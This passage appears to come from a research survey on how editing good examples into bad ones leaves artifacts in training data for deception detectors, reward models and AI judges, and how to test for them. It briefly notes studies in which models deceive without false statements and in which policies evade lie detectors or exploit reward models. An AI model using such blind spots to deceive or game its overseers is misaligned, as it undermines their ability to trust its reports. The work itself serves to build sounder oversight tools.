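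Another workaround is to look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its intent. These are easier to label, but this approach leaves out true but misleading statements. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some open models could reliably deceive without saying anything false. Training data made only of true and false statements contain no examples of this kind of deception, which is a form of narrow edit coverage.

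### Detecting human deception from text

Some older datasets used to study human deception took truthful hotel or product reviews from real sources and asked people to write deceptive ones separately. The source of a text therefore predicts its label, as in HaluEval.

Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, built three collections of arguments in German and English to avoid relying on factual errors. Participants argued in favour of a statement and reported whether they believed it. An argument counted as deceptive if it contradicted the writer's belief, even if the statement was true. In two of the collections, participants reported their beliefs both before and after writing, because arguing for a claim can change the writer's mind.

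The linguistic cues that earlier studies had associated with lying barely correlated with the labels in the new data. Velutharambath and colleagues also tested classifiers based on such cues, pretrained language models and larger instruction-following models. Some did well on older datasets, but all were near chance on the new ones. The larger models tended to classify most texts as truthful.

Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that artifacts probably explain much of the earlier success. Their results fit that explanation but do not isolate the effect of artifacts, because the new task may also be harder. A person can argue competently for a claim they do not believe, and the text may contain no evidence of what they believe. In that case, a detector would fail on the new data even if it had learned genuine signs of lying from the old data.

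## Do reward models learn the edit when bad answers are made from good ones?

A detector that responds to traces of editing gives misleading warnings. A reward model with the same flaw can pass it on to the model that developers train with its scores. Editing is also a tempting way to make preference data, because the data consists of pairs and editing a good answer produces a matching bad one.

Very little research tests whether reward models learn the edit. No published experiment seems to compare a reward model trained on edited rejected answers with one trained on natural ones. The argument that reward models do learn the edit relies mostly on the training objective and on measurements of how rewriting changes the scores of existing reward models.

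### The pairwise loss

A reward model gives each answer a number, *R*. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, give the usual loss for a pair of answers, which is

−log σ(Δ), with Δ = *R*(preferred) − *R*(rejected).

Here σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^−Δ) is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference. Equal rewards give a loss of 0.69, and a reward gap of 4 in favor of the preferred answer gives a loss of 0.02.

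Only the difference matters, so anything the two answers share cancels. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, each training step changes a feature's weight in proportion to

(1 − σ(Δ)) × (its value in the preferred answer − its value in the rejected answer).

Suppose a feature has the value 1 in every rejected answer and 0 in every preferred one. The second factor is then −1 for every pair, so every step lowers the feature's weight. The formula doesn't depend on what the feature means, so this happens whether the feature is a false claim or a stray double space. Similarly, a feature found only in preferred answers gains weight at every step.

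Once an edit signature alone produces a gap of 4, the first factor has fallen from 0.5 to 0.018. Training then has little effect on the other weights, even if the model still can't recognise the error that made the answer bad.

Some developers soften the loss by treating each recorded preference as possibly wrong. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* assumes a 5% chance of error, so the loss is lowest at a finite reward gap of about 2.9, where σ(Δ) is 0.95. This limits the size of the gap, but the reward model can still produce all of it from the signature alone.

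The earlier worked example, in which *r* measured the property and *s* a trace of editing, also applies to reward models. If the two answers in each pair vary independently, the pairwise loss gives the same weights as before, 2*r* − 3*s*, so the reward model ranks natural negatives just as poorly. It does even worse when someone has edited a good answer without harming it, giving that answer a lower reward than an untouched bad one 84% of the time.

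### A judge trained on spoiled text

Edited negatives have recently been used in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from large amounts of raw text. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Meta that splits documents into an opening and the next 128 tokens, and has the model being trained write its own continuations. A stronger model's judgments determine which continuations the model being trained learns to imitate or avoid.

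To train one such judge, the team had Llama 3.3 70B spoil continuations taken from web text, books and other sources. They told it to imitate the original closely but include factual inaccuracies or unsafe content. The judge, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, saw the original and the spoiled version, reasoned in writing and chose one. It received a reward of 1 for choosing the original and 0 otherwise. This reward has the same weakness as the pairwise loss, since the judge can get it by using any clue that identifies the original. The team showed every pair in both orders, which made 75,432 training examples and prevented the judge from relying on position.

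Before training, Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 45–56% of the time, depending on the type of text, and the 70B version 66–85% of the time. After training, the 8B model scored above 90% on validation pairs. It may have learned to notice inaccuracies, but it could also have learned to recognise Llama's style, because Llama had written every spoiled continuation and almost none of the originals.

Tan and colleagues report that the untrained models tended to choose the continuation that felt more complete, and they considered this the models' main problem. This tendency would lower accuracy only if the spoiled version was often the more complete one. That is plausible, because an original cut to a fixed length can stop in the middle of a sentence, while a language model asked to rewrite it may finish the sentence. Training corrected the tendency, but it could have done so by teaching the judge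 either to ignore completeness, as instructed in its prompt, or to choose whichever text breaks off.

Two results suggest that the judge learned more than a simple clue. First, its score on spoiled text kept rising throughout the 500 training steps, whereas an obvious signature would probably have produced a quick jump and then a plateau. Second, the judge was also useful on text that nobody had spoiled. In one experiment, the team used it to train a 1.4-billion-parameter model for safety and quality. On ordinary openings, GPT-OSS-120B, a larger model from OpenAI, preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 73.6% of the time. This second result is not decisive, because a judge that merely favoured web-like text might also improve such a small model.

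The team also compared this judge with GPT-OSS-120B, which was given a prompt and had no training on spoiled text. Models trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge generally did slightly better than those trained with the smaller judge. However, GPT-OSS-120B also graded some of the results, which may have favoured the models it had helped train. The main gains reported in factuality came from using GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, so spoiled text did not contribute to them.

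### Rewritten reasoning steps in VersaPRM

In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Their main data were unedited solutions that Llama 3.1 8B wrote to 5,750 multiple-choice questions in subjects from law to physics. Llama 3.1 70B looked for the first wrong step in each of the 84,098 solutions and found one in 47,163. The team checked a sample by hand and agreed with 83% of the verdicts that a solution was correct and 70% of the verdicts that it contained an error.

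They then made 73,829 more incorrect steps by rewriting correct ones. Llama 3.1 70B read a correct solution, chose a step where the reasoning could plausibly go wrong, and rewrote it in the same style. Each prompt offered two error types, drawn at random from five:

- a contradiction of an earlier step
- an irrelevant statement
- a factual error
- a false assumption about the question
- a misreading of information in the question

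Adding these rewritten steps did not significantly improve the reward model, so Zeng and colleagues left the details to an appendix. The results there are slightly more favourable, because they helped in subjects far from mathematics when the model's scores weighted a vote among several solutions.

This is the closest available comparison of reward models trained with and without edited negatives. It tests whether edited steps improve a large set of natural errors, which is an easier test than whether they can replace those errors. An edit signature could explain the weak result. The 70B model wrote all the added errors, while the 8B model wrote the correct steps and the natural errors, so a reward model could learn to penalize the 70B model's style. This would have neither helped nor hurt in the main tests, where the 8B model wrote every solution.

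Other explanations fit equally well. The reward model may already have learned most of what it could from the natural errors, or some rewritten steps may have been correct. Scoring the 70B model's correct solutions with both versions of the reward model would help separate these possibilities. A version that had learned to penalize the larger model's style should give those solutions lower scores.

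### Honesty pairs in DolusChat

DolusChat, the lie-detection dataset described in the last section, consists of examples generated whole rather than edited pairs. To build it, Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash write background facts, a question, a truthful reply and a deceptive reply for each example. In one, an internal log records that an app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and mentions that use of the app rose by 12%.

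In DolusChat, neither reply is an edit of the other and both come from the same kind of source, so the dataset has no edit signature in the strict sense. The phrasing of a lie can still reveal it. In the example, the truthful reply begins with "Yes" and the lie with "No", and Cundy and Gleave found that their lie detector relied somewhat on the syntax of the reply.

Their experiments also don't show what a reward model learns when the truthful reply is always preferred, because lies appeared among both the preferred and the rejected replies. The simulated labellers could be fooled, and they preferred a lie to the truth about 73% of the time if the detector missed it. If the detector caught the lie, their formula gives a 12% chance of preferring it. A few hundred other training examples, such as random tokens and truncated replies, were closer to edited negatives. These all had a fixed reward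 of −5 and were included to stop the trained model from exploiting the reward model with nonsense.

### Measuring the effect of a rewrite

Editing can affect a reward model's scores even if the model never trained on edited answers. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for measuring how much a reward model responds to an attribute, such as length or positive sentiment, separately from the effect of rewriting. Comparing average rewards with and without the attribute can mislead. If the negative film reviews also contain more typos, for example, the comparison mixes the effects of sentiment and typos.

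The quantity they wanted is the *average treatment effect*,

E[*R*(*X*, *Y*(1)) − *R*(*X*, *Y*(0))].

Here *X* is the question, *Y*(1) is an answer with the attribute, and *Y*(0) is the same answer without it. Only one of the two answers exists, so a language model has to write the other.

The single-rewrite estimator compares each original with its rewrite, always subtracting the reward of the version without the attribute from the reward of the version with it. The trouble is that language models also change things nobody asked them to change. Suppose these unrequested changes raise the reward by *g*₁ on average for answers that start with the attribute and by *g*₀ for answers that start without it. If a share *p* of the answers start with it, the estimate is off by

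(1 − *p*)*g*₀ − *pg*₁.

The two parts cancel if the groups are equally large and gain equally from rewriting. Otherwise, the estimated effect of the attribute includes an effect of the rewrite.

Reber and colleagues demonstrated the bias with an attribute that should not matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did, and had GPT-4o change the opening and then change it back. In one example, they had scrambled 30% of the words:

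| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original ("It wsa great…") | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| First rewrite ("Great to see…") | No | No | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite ("It was great…") | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate for this review is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0. GPT-4o had corrected the typos without being asked, which made starting with a vowel appear to lower the reward by two points. If half of all reviews started with a vowel and gained two points from rewriting, as this one did, while the others gained nothing, the estimate over the whole collection would be −1.

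The double-rewrite estimator, which gives RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator) its name, leaves out the original's reward and compares the rewards of the two rewrites. For this review, the result is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0. Across the whole collection, the single-rewrite estimate moved further below zero as the team added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero.

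The method assumes that unrequested changes follow the same distribution in both directions of rewriting, so that GPT-4o is as likely to fix typos when it removes the attribute as when it restores it. It also assumes that the reward is the sum of two parts, one that depends on the attribute and on features that rewriting leaves alone, and another that depends on features that rewriting may change. The second part then has the same expected value for both rewrites, so it cancels out on average when one reward is subtracted from the other. Reber and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the estimate is correct on average and its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples.

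Both assumptions are doubtful if the attribute is truth. A language model can make a correct answer wrong by inventing something, but it has to know the right answer to reverse the change. A reward model might also reward tidy prose only when the content is correct, which would violate the second assumption. The published tests cover sentiment, length, complexity and helpfulness, but not truth.

A related problem appears in a second printed example, where GPT-4o was asked to make a review that began "My girlfriend" start with a vowel. It wrote "An ex-girlfriend", and the second rewrite kept the "ex". The reward hardly changed, so the error did not distort the estimate, but the same error would put a wrong label into a dataset of true and false statements.

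For real reward models, comparing average rewards gave much larger estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known tendency to favour long answers may mainly reflect other differences between long and short answers in the evaluation data.

### Signatures that oppose the label

An edited preference dataset makes the same comparison as the single-rewrite estimator, but every original is a good answer and every rewrite is a bad one, so *p* = 1 and nothing offsets *g*₁. Suppose an inserted error lowers the reward by 1.5 points and the accompanying tidying raises it by 2. An existing reward model will then score the wrong answer half a point above the right one. If a developer used such pairs to test the reward model, the model would appear not to penalise the error, even though it had done so correctly.

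An answer from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from the web, shows the size of the rewriting effect. The reward model ArmoRM gave the original, a lower-case answer about the controls of shooting games, a reward of 0.117. GPT-4o's longer version scored 0.155, and a second rewrite that shortened it scored 0.147. The single-rewrite estimate of the effect of length is the full rise of 0.038, while the double-rewrite estimate is only 0.007.

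However, rewriting can either raise or lower the reward. Reber and colleagues print eight ELI5 examples, six of which had a higher reward after two rewrites than at the start. Only four of ten chatbot replies had a higher reward after GPT-4o rewrote them to change their sentiment and then change it back. Some of these replies had been neutral, so restoring "negative" sentiment made them worse. One reply originally described bouillabaisse as a great example of a seafood soup. After the two rewrites, it called bouillabaisse a disappointing example, and its reward fell by half.

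Training on edited pairs would teach a reward model to penalise whatever the rewrites had in common. If GPT-4o tidied casual human answers while making them wrong, the model would learn to penalise tidy writing, which users generally want. If the originals were already polished machine-written answers, there would be less to tidy, and the shared trait might be weaker or different. Completeness seems to be a similarly appealing trait of the spoiled continuations in the Meta experiment, since it led untrained judges to the wrong answer.

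Pathmanathan and Huang searched for answers that a reward model misjudges. They steered one language model towards words that lowered the reward as it wrote good answers, and another towards words that raised the reward as it wrote bad ones. They then added the misjudged answers to the training data with the correct preferences. On average, the retrained reward models were more robust to padding in the test answers and to harmful words being repeated, capitalised or misspelled. The added data included new machine-written answers among both the preferred and the rejected answers, so being machine-written did not by itself mark an answer as bad. Their study shows that reward models can be sensitive to superficial changes, but it does not show that training on edited negatives causes this sensitivity.

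### Upgrades, degradations and ties in Crome

Crome is a method for training reward models on many rewritten answers. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) started from UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 preference pairs. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash name five attributes that determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy and relevance, and then rewrite answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time. The reward model learned to rank an improved answer above its original and a worsened answer below it.

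This design partly offsets the edit signature, because Gemini wrote the preferred answer in one kind of pair and the rejected answer in the other. A trace shared by all of Gemini's rewrites would therefore be rewarded as often as penalized, provided that the two kinds of pair are equally common and their rewrites carry similar traces.

The method also uses pairs labelled as ties. The main kind takes two existing answers and attaches them to an unrelated question, so that both are equally useless. For a tie, the loss is

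−½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

which is smallest when the two rewards are equal. The published formula for the total loss subtracts this term, which would drive the rewards apart, but the accompanying text makes clear that the aim is to bring them together.

The table shows accuracy for reward models built on Gemma 2 9B that read both answers at once. RRM is an earlier method that also adds training pairs, mostly by mixing in answers to other questions. RewardBench is a standard test of reward models, and reWordBench repeats it with the text changed in ways that should not affect the ranking, such as paraphrasing and added punctuation.

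| Training method | UltraFeedback | RewardBench | RewardBench, safety part | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 74.6% | 81.2% | 77.5% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 74.7% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 74.0% | 87.8% | 87.1% | 72.7% |

For reward models that score each answer separately, Crome's advantage over RRM on RewardBench was smaller, at 2.0 points, and Crome did 3.3 points worse than RRM on the benchmark's hard chat questions. The strength of the rewriting model explains part of Crome's advantage. When the open model Gemma 3 27B replaced Gemini, Crome scored 85.2% on RewardBench and 67.9% on reWordBench, and its gains over RRM fell to about half and two fifths of their original size. The amount of data cannot explain the advantage, because both methods' training sets were about 3.5 times the size of the original.

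### Do the ties remove the edit signature?

Srivastava and colleagues designed the ties to suppress cues such as length and formatting, and did not set out to remove traces of rewriting. They compared three kinds:

| Kind of tie | The two answers |
|---|---|
| Unrelated question | Two existing answers, original or rewritten, moved to a question that neither addresses |
| Matched content | The preferred answer, and the rejected answer rewritten to have the same content |
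| Paraphrase | An answer and a machine-written paraphrase of it |

The last two kinds address the signature most directly. Each compares an answer from the dataset with a machine rewrite that is supposed to be equally good, so any reward difference caused by rewriting increases the loss. A paraphrase is a label-preserving edit, but it may leave different traces from an edit that makes an answer worse.

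Ties with unrelated questions can also pair an original answer with its degraded version. But a reward model could satisfy them by learning to give equal rewards whenever neither answer fits the question, and still penalise rewriting when the answers do fit. These ties may even make the model less sensitive to some errors. For example, a false statement about the capital of France is false whatever the question, yet the tie trains the model to reward it as highly as the true version.

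All versions with ties beat the version without them. The version with unrelated questions scored highest on RewardBench, and the version with matched content scored highest on reWordBench. Neither result isolates the effect of the edit signature. Many reWordBench changes apply to both answers, so a penalty for altered text would lower both rewards and largely cancel in the ranking. The ties may also have helped by reducing the model's reliance on length, formatting or some other cue. A version trained on degraded answers without upgraded ones would have been more informative, because that matches the usual design of genuine examples and edited negatives.

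The theory behind Crome doesn't settle this question either. Srivastava and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, training on rewritten pairs recovers the attributes that determine quality even when there are many irrelevant ones. But the proof assumes that each rewrite changes one quality attribute and nothing else, which rules out any trace of the editing itself. They acknowledge that real rewrites are imperfect and may add noise, but more data would not average out a trace that appears in every rewrite.

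Filtering could also upset the balance between upgrades and degradations. Before the final training, the team kept mainly the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model was wrong or unsure. If rewriting by itself raises the reward, as it did for most of the printed ELI5 answers, the ordinary model would rank most upgraded answers correctly, and the filter would remove those pairs. The model would more often be wrong or unsure about degraded answers, so the filter would keep more of those pairs. Most of the remaining rewrites would then be rejected answers, and the reward model being trained could again lower its loss by penalising signs of rewriting.

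## How can one test whether a detector has learned the edit?

Many of the results so far could be due to an edit signature, narrow edit coverage or a mismatch between edited and natural negatives. Five tests can help tell these failures apart. Partial-input baselines and classifiers that recognise edits test the dataset, while label-preserving edits, held-out edit types and natural negatives test a trained detector.

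### Hiding part of the input

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, describe four steps for running a partial-input baseline:

1. Choose which part of the input to keep, such as the claim without its evidence.
2. Reduce every training and test example to that part.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the reduced training set.
4. Test it on the reduced test set.

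If the input has only one part, the tester can reduce it to surface features instead. Voznyuk and Grabovoy (2026) did this in *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* for ten datasets of human-written and machine-written scientific text. They gave a simple classifier 27 features, such as sentence length and the rate of line breaks, but no words. On three sets of abstracts, its F1 score, averaged over the two classes, ranged from 0.95 to nearly 1. The human-written abstracts had kept the line breaks of their source files, whereas the machine-written ones were single blocks of text.

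This test needs only the dataset and its labels. If the classifier scores above chance, the visible part contains a clue to the label, which could be an edit signature, a memorised fact or an error that is obvious without the evidence. Local mutual information can help find the phrases responsible. The classifier must not have access to the answer key, though the text-similarity control in *PARALLAX* apparently did.

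A probe can be compared with a classifier that reads the text but not the activations. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to recognise which capabilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes were right 79% of the time and two text classifiers about 62%, so the probes used information that those classifiers missed. In a lie-detection dataset, the extra information could still be a trace of the instruction to lie, so the text classifier should also see the prompt.

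### What a partial-input baseline cannot show

A score at chance does not prove that a dataset is clean, because a clue may be visible only when the parts are combined. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this by adding a code word to each premise and each hypothesis in an inference dataset:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
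| Premise has C | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| Premise has E | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Each code word appears equally often with every label, so one code word alone does not help predict the label. A model that sees both code words can label every example correctly without understanding either sentence.

Feng and colleagues also looked for such clues in SNLI. BERT scored 70.1% when given only the hypothesis and 74.6% when also given the last noun of the premise. With the noun, it correctly classified 15% of the examples it had previously got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying" and the noun was "camera". They consider the noun an artifact because it is useless to a person. That is debatable, since children in photo captions often smile at cameras, but relying on this association doesn't establish whether the boy is crying.

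Edited negatives can easily contain a clue of this kind. If a builder copies true sentences from an article and changes one word in each to make false ones, a detector can flag any sentence that does not appear word for word in the article. A baseline given only the sentence would not reveal this shortcut.

A high baseline score can mislead too, because a model with the full input may not use the shortcut. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) call partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs" in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They chose examples that a partial-input or simple word-based model had labelled correctly, then edited the context to change the right answer while keeping the part that had given away the original one. RoBERTa, trained on the original data with the full input, was right on about 73% of the 300 edited SNLI examples. A model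 that ignored the context would have failed on most of them. However, RoBERTa scored 91% on ordinary examples, and only 42% when the edit turned a neutral pair into an entailment, so it may still have relied on the shortcut in some cases.

Whether models use the shortcut depends on the dataset. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) replaced the premise with a random one, which should make the answer neutral. Models trained on MultiNLI changed only 47–82% of their non-neutral answers. In a similar test on SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering dataset, models changed at least 97% of their answers, although partial-input baselines were also strong on that dataset. A model that only compares words would also pass the premise test, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis.

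A detector may be unable to use the clue because its tokenizer, the program that splits text into units before the model processes it, has removed it. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that the tokenizer of the model DeBERTa discards line breaks and repeated spaces; RoBERTa's tokenizer keeps them. On the three sets of abstracts, RoBERTa scored above 0.99 and DeBERTa scored 0.69–0.77.

### Editing without changing the label

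One can test a trained detector directly by giving it label-preserving edits from the tool that made the negatives. A language model can receive the original prompt without the instruction to add an error, or a program can make two changes that cancel out, as in "did not open its east wing in 1978". Double rewriting makes a change and then reverses it. People then need to check that the edited texts are still true. If the detector flags many of them but few unedited ones, it is responding to the editing.

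Control edits must leave the same traces as the edits that produced the negatives. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) had a language model introduce logical flaws into papers and compared these with neutral edits, such as switching between American and British spelling or moving tables to the end. The flaws had no significant effect on AI-written reviews. The neutral edits are useful for measuring general sensitivity, but they would be a poor control for an edit signature because changing the spelling leaves different traces from rewriting a claim.

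The result can also depend on which label-preserving text is used. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, deception probes raised false alarms at least 87% of the time when an actor recited a deceptive line, but less than 36% of the time when a writing assistant paraphrased one. A tester who tried only paraphrases would have rated the probes much more favorably.

Another version of the test moves the suspected clue while leaving the error in place. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) studied models that read the log of an AI agent's actions and identify the step where it went wrong. In one dataset, the builders had injected an error at a single step, and the agent's written reasoning stopped at that step in 310 of 311 logs. Models fine-tuned on these logs found the error at least 99.7% of the time. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the later steps. The fine-tuned models'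 accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the accuracy of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been trained on the dataset, fell by 4 and 9 points.

The fine-tuned judges had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, but at most 8.4% of their answers moved to the new stopping point. A tester who counted only those answers would have missed most of the effect.

### Subtracting a placebo edit

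A detector may be sensitive to any change, so the test needs a comparison. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of medical questions when they swapped the patient's gender, and to 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. The first figure alone is therefore not evidence of gender bias. They recommend a placebo edit that changes about as many tokens as the edit of interest. They also recommend comparing the model's probabilities, because a fall from 0.95 to 0.85 matters but does not change the answer.

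Voznyuk and Grabovoy built a placebo into their test of machine-text detectors. Let *T* be the machine-written texts that a detector originally recognised. A program makes two versions of each: one formatted like the dataset's human texts and one, the placebo, formatted like its machine-written texts. The program can change line breaks, spaces, quotation marks and dashes but no letters or digits. The net Artifact Reliance Score is

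ARS_net = (share of *T* judged human with human formatting) − (share of *T* judged human with machine formatting).

Suppose a detector recognised 200 texts. If human formatting reverses 110 of these decisions and the placebo reverses 10, the score is 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50.

This score covers only texts that the detector originally got right. If it recognised only a few, those may be the texts with the most machine-like formatting, which the edit changes most. Voznyuk and Grabovoy therefore prefer a second measure, the average fall in the detector's machine score over all machine-written texts, again minus the fall from the placebo.

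They tested three public detectors, none trained on these datasets. The table gives the range over the three sets of abstracts, and results for a set of paper introductions in which the machine-written texts had the line breaks instead:

| Detector | Abstracts, decisions reversed | Abstracts, fall in score | Introductions, decisions reversed | Introductions, fall in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT detector | 42–58% | 0.20 to 0.27 | −34% | −0.17 |
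| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 23–35% | 0.12 to 0.14 | −0.5% | −0.01 |
| RADAR | 5–18% | −0.02 to 0.01 | 3.5% | 0.05 |

The paper's abstract gives 20–27% as the share of decisions reversed, but those figures are the fall in average score.

The negative result for the ChatGPT detector is strong evidence that it treats line breaks as a sign of human writing. On the introductions, the placebo, which added the line breaks, reversed 41.8% of the detector's correct decisions, while human formatting reversed 7.9%. If the detector were just generally unstable, the reversals would not depend on the line breaks in this way. The second measure is useful because decisions can change even when the average score barely moves, as happened with RADAR, where up to 18% of correct decisions were reversed.

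The 27-feature classifier's score helped predict this reliance. Across the ten datasets, it had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the share of the ChatGPT detector's decisions that were reversed. However, it did not predict how badly detectors trained on one dataset would do on the others.

The same design could test for a signature in edited negatives. The tester would take false sentences that the detector flags and remove the trace of editing without making them true. In the museum example, the clumsy sentence could become "After two years of repairs, the museum still did not open its east wing in 1987." A placebo of similar size would keep the ill-fitting phrase, as in "In 1987, the museum did not open its east wing, after two years of repairs." If the detector passes many more repaired sentences than placebos, it relied on the clumsiness.

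Repairing a sentence would be harder than changing line breaks. A program can verify that formatting edits leave the words unchanged, but a person has to check that a repaired sentence is still false. The repair may also add its own traces.

### Leaving out an edit type

One can test for narrow edit coverage by training a detector without one edit type, such as changed numbers, and then testing it on that type. The result is compared with that of a second detector, trained on the same number of examples but with every edit type included. If only the first detector does badly, it failed to generalise. If both do badly, the left-out type may be hard to detect.

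Testing a detector on an edit type held out of its training data requires a record of how the builder made each negative, and the detector must be retrained. The main weakness of this test is that one tool often makes all the edit types, so a detector that has learned the tool's style can do well on the held-out type.

For instructed lies, the tester can instead leave one wording of the instruction out of training. Jayabahu did this with probes trained to separate honest from deceptive instructions, then measured how well they detected when the model actually obeyed the deceptive instruction. The AUROC was 0.607 for one left-out wording and 0.080 for another. The other three wordings had too few cases to evaluate, so even five variants may give only a rough answer.

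### Testing on natural negatives

Testing the detector on natural negatives, which are errors that were not created by editing, shows whether it works on the errors it is meant to catch. The genuine examples in the test should come from the same source as the errors, such as accurate and inaccurate sentences by the same model. Otherwise, the detector may succeed by recognising the source.

A drop in performance does not identify the cause, and natural errors may differ from edited ones in subject or difficulty. Xu and Gao examined another dataset of agent logs, with 108 injected errors and 55 natural ones. They compared two detectors trained on that dataset's other logs with GPT-4.1, which had only instructions:

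| Detector | Injected errors found | Natural errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier, one turn at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Probe on Qwen3-8B | 77.8% | 30.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% |

GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the natural errors, so they were not harder for every detector. But all the coding errors were injected, while most errors in the agentic tasks were natural. When the comparison was limited to agentic tasks, the gap between injected and natural errors shrank from 45.7 to 12.5 points for the classifier and from 46.9 to 8.5 for the probe, and neither remaining gap was statistically significant. The difference between coding and agentic tasks may therefore explain much of the original gap.

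### Detecting the edit directly

The fifth test checks whether a classifier can recognise editing when every text has the same label. The tester collects true texts and edited versions of them that are still true, keeps each pair in the same half of the data, and trains a classifier to tell edited texts from untouched ones. Because every text is true, accuracy above chance means that the editing tool leaves a trace unrelated to truth.

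Jayabahu ran a similar check on activations. Every reply in the test avoided stating the secret value, so none was a lie. Probes could still separate replies that followed honest instructions from those that followed deceptive ones, so a high score on that task is not evidence that a probe detects lies.

A positive result shows that a signature exists but not that the detector uses it. For evidence that it does, the tester can check whether the true texts that seem most heavily edited also receive the highest falsehood scores. A negative result may only mean that the classifier was too weak. Larger classifiers, for example, recognised OpenAI's inserted bugs better than small ones did. A negative result may also mean that the label-preserving edits lack a trace that appears when the tool makes a text false.

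### An invented audit

Suppose a builder has three detectors for summary sentences that a news article does not support. One language model wrote all the summaries, and people labelled the sentences. A program made the edited negatives from accurate sentences, using only negations and name swaps for training. The builder tests each detector on 200 new sentences of each kind. These are the average scores, where 1 means "certainly false":

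| Sentences | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched, true | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Edited, still true | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Edited, false, edit types used in training | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Edited, false, other edit types | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.82 |
| Naturally false | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

On the usual test, which compares untouched true sentences with familiar edited negatives, the detectors look identical. Each has a gap of 0.80.

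For detector A, editing a sentence without making it false raises the score by 0.55, from 0.10 to 0.65, while falsehood adds only 0.25. The detector also scores true edited sentences higher than naturally false ones. This pattern indicates that it has learned an edit signature. Its 0.80 on new edit types does not rule this out, because the same program made those edits.

Detector B barely responds to harmless editing. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.3, the rise of 0.04 has a standard error of 0.03, so it could be due to chance. The detector's low score on new edit types suggests that its training edits covered too few kinds of error, and sorting the natural errors by kind supports this. Suppose 60 of them involve a wrong name or a negation and average 0.80, while the other 140 average 0.16. Then the detector works on natural errors of the kinds it trained on and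 misses most of the rest.

Detector C passes both tests on edited text but still misses natural errors. If the 60 errors of familiar types average only 0.28, a lack of edit types cannot be the main reason for the misses, which suggests a mismatch between edited and natural negatives. Before accepting that explanation, the builder should recheck the labels and give the same sentences to people or to a general-purpose model. If they also miss the natural errors, those errors may be hard to detect.

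Real detectors can have several failures at once, and reliance on a signature can hide the others. Detector A might do badly on new edit types if they lacked the program's usual traces, so the builder should remove the signature and repeat the held-out test.

The table shows the result to expect from each test when a detector has only one of the failures:

| Test | Edit signature | Narrow edit coverage | Mismatch with natural negatives |
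|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-input or surface baseline | Often above chance, but chance does not rule it out | Uninformative | Uninformative |
| Label-preserving edits, minus a placebo | Many false alarms | Few false alarms | Few false alarms |
| Held-out edit types | Little drop if the same tool made them | Large drop | Little drop |
| Natural negatives | Many misses | Misses mainly error types absent from training | Misses even familiar error types |
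| Classifier for edited against untouched text | Above chance if it is strong enough | Uninformative | Uninformative |

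## Which ways of building the data avoid the artifact?

A builder can weaken an edit signature by also editing the examples labeled genuine, or by filtering out examples whose signature reveals their label. Neither method adds new kinds of error, so if the edits cover too few kinds, the builder needs to make more varied edits. If the edited negatives differ from natural ones, the mismatch is hard to fix without collecting natural negatives, which are expensive to find and difficult to label.

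### Editing the genuine examples too

If genuine examples also receive label-preserving edits, signs of editing no longer identify a negative. The symmetric fact-checking pairs, VitaminC and Crome's tie-labelled pairs use related ideas. The most direct test used CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. Several teams had trained CLIP to attend to details by using edited negatives, captions with a small change that made them wrong.

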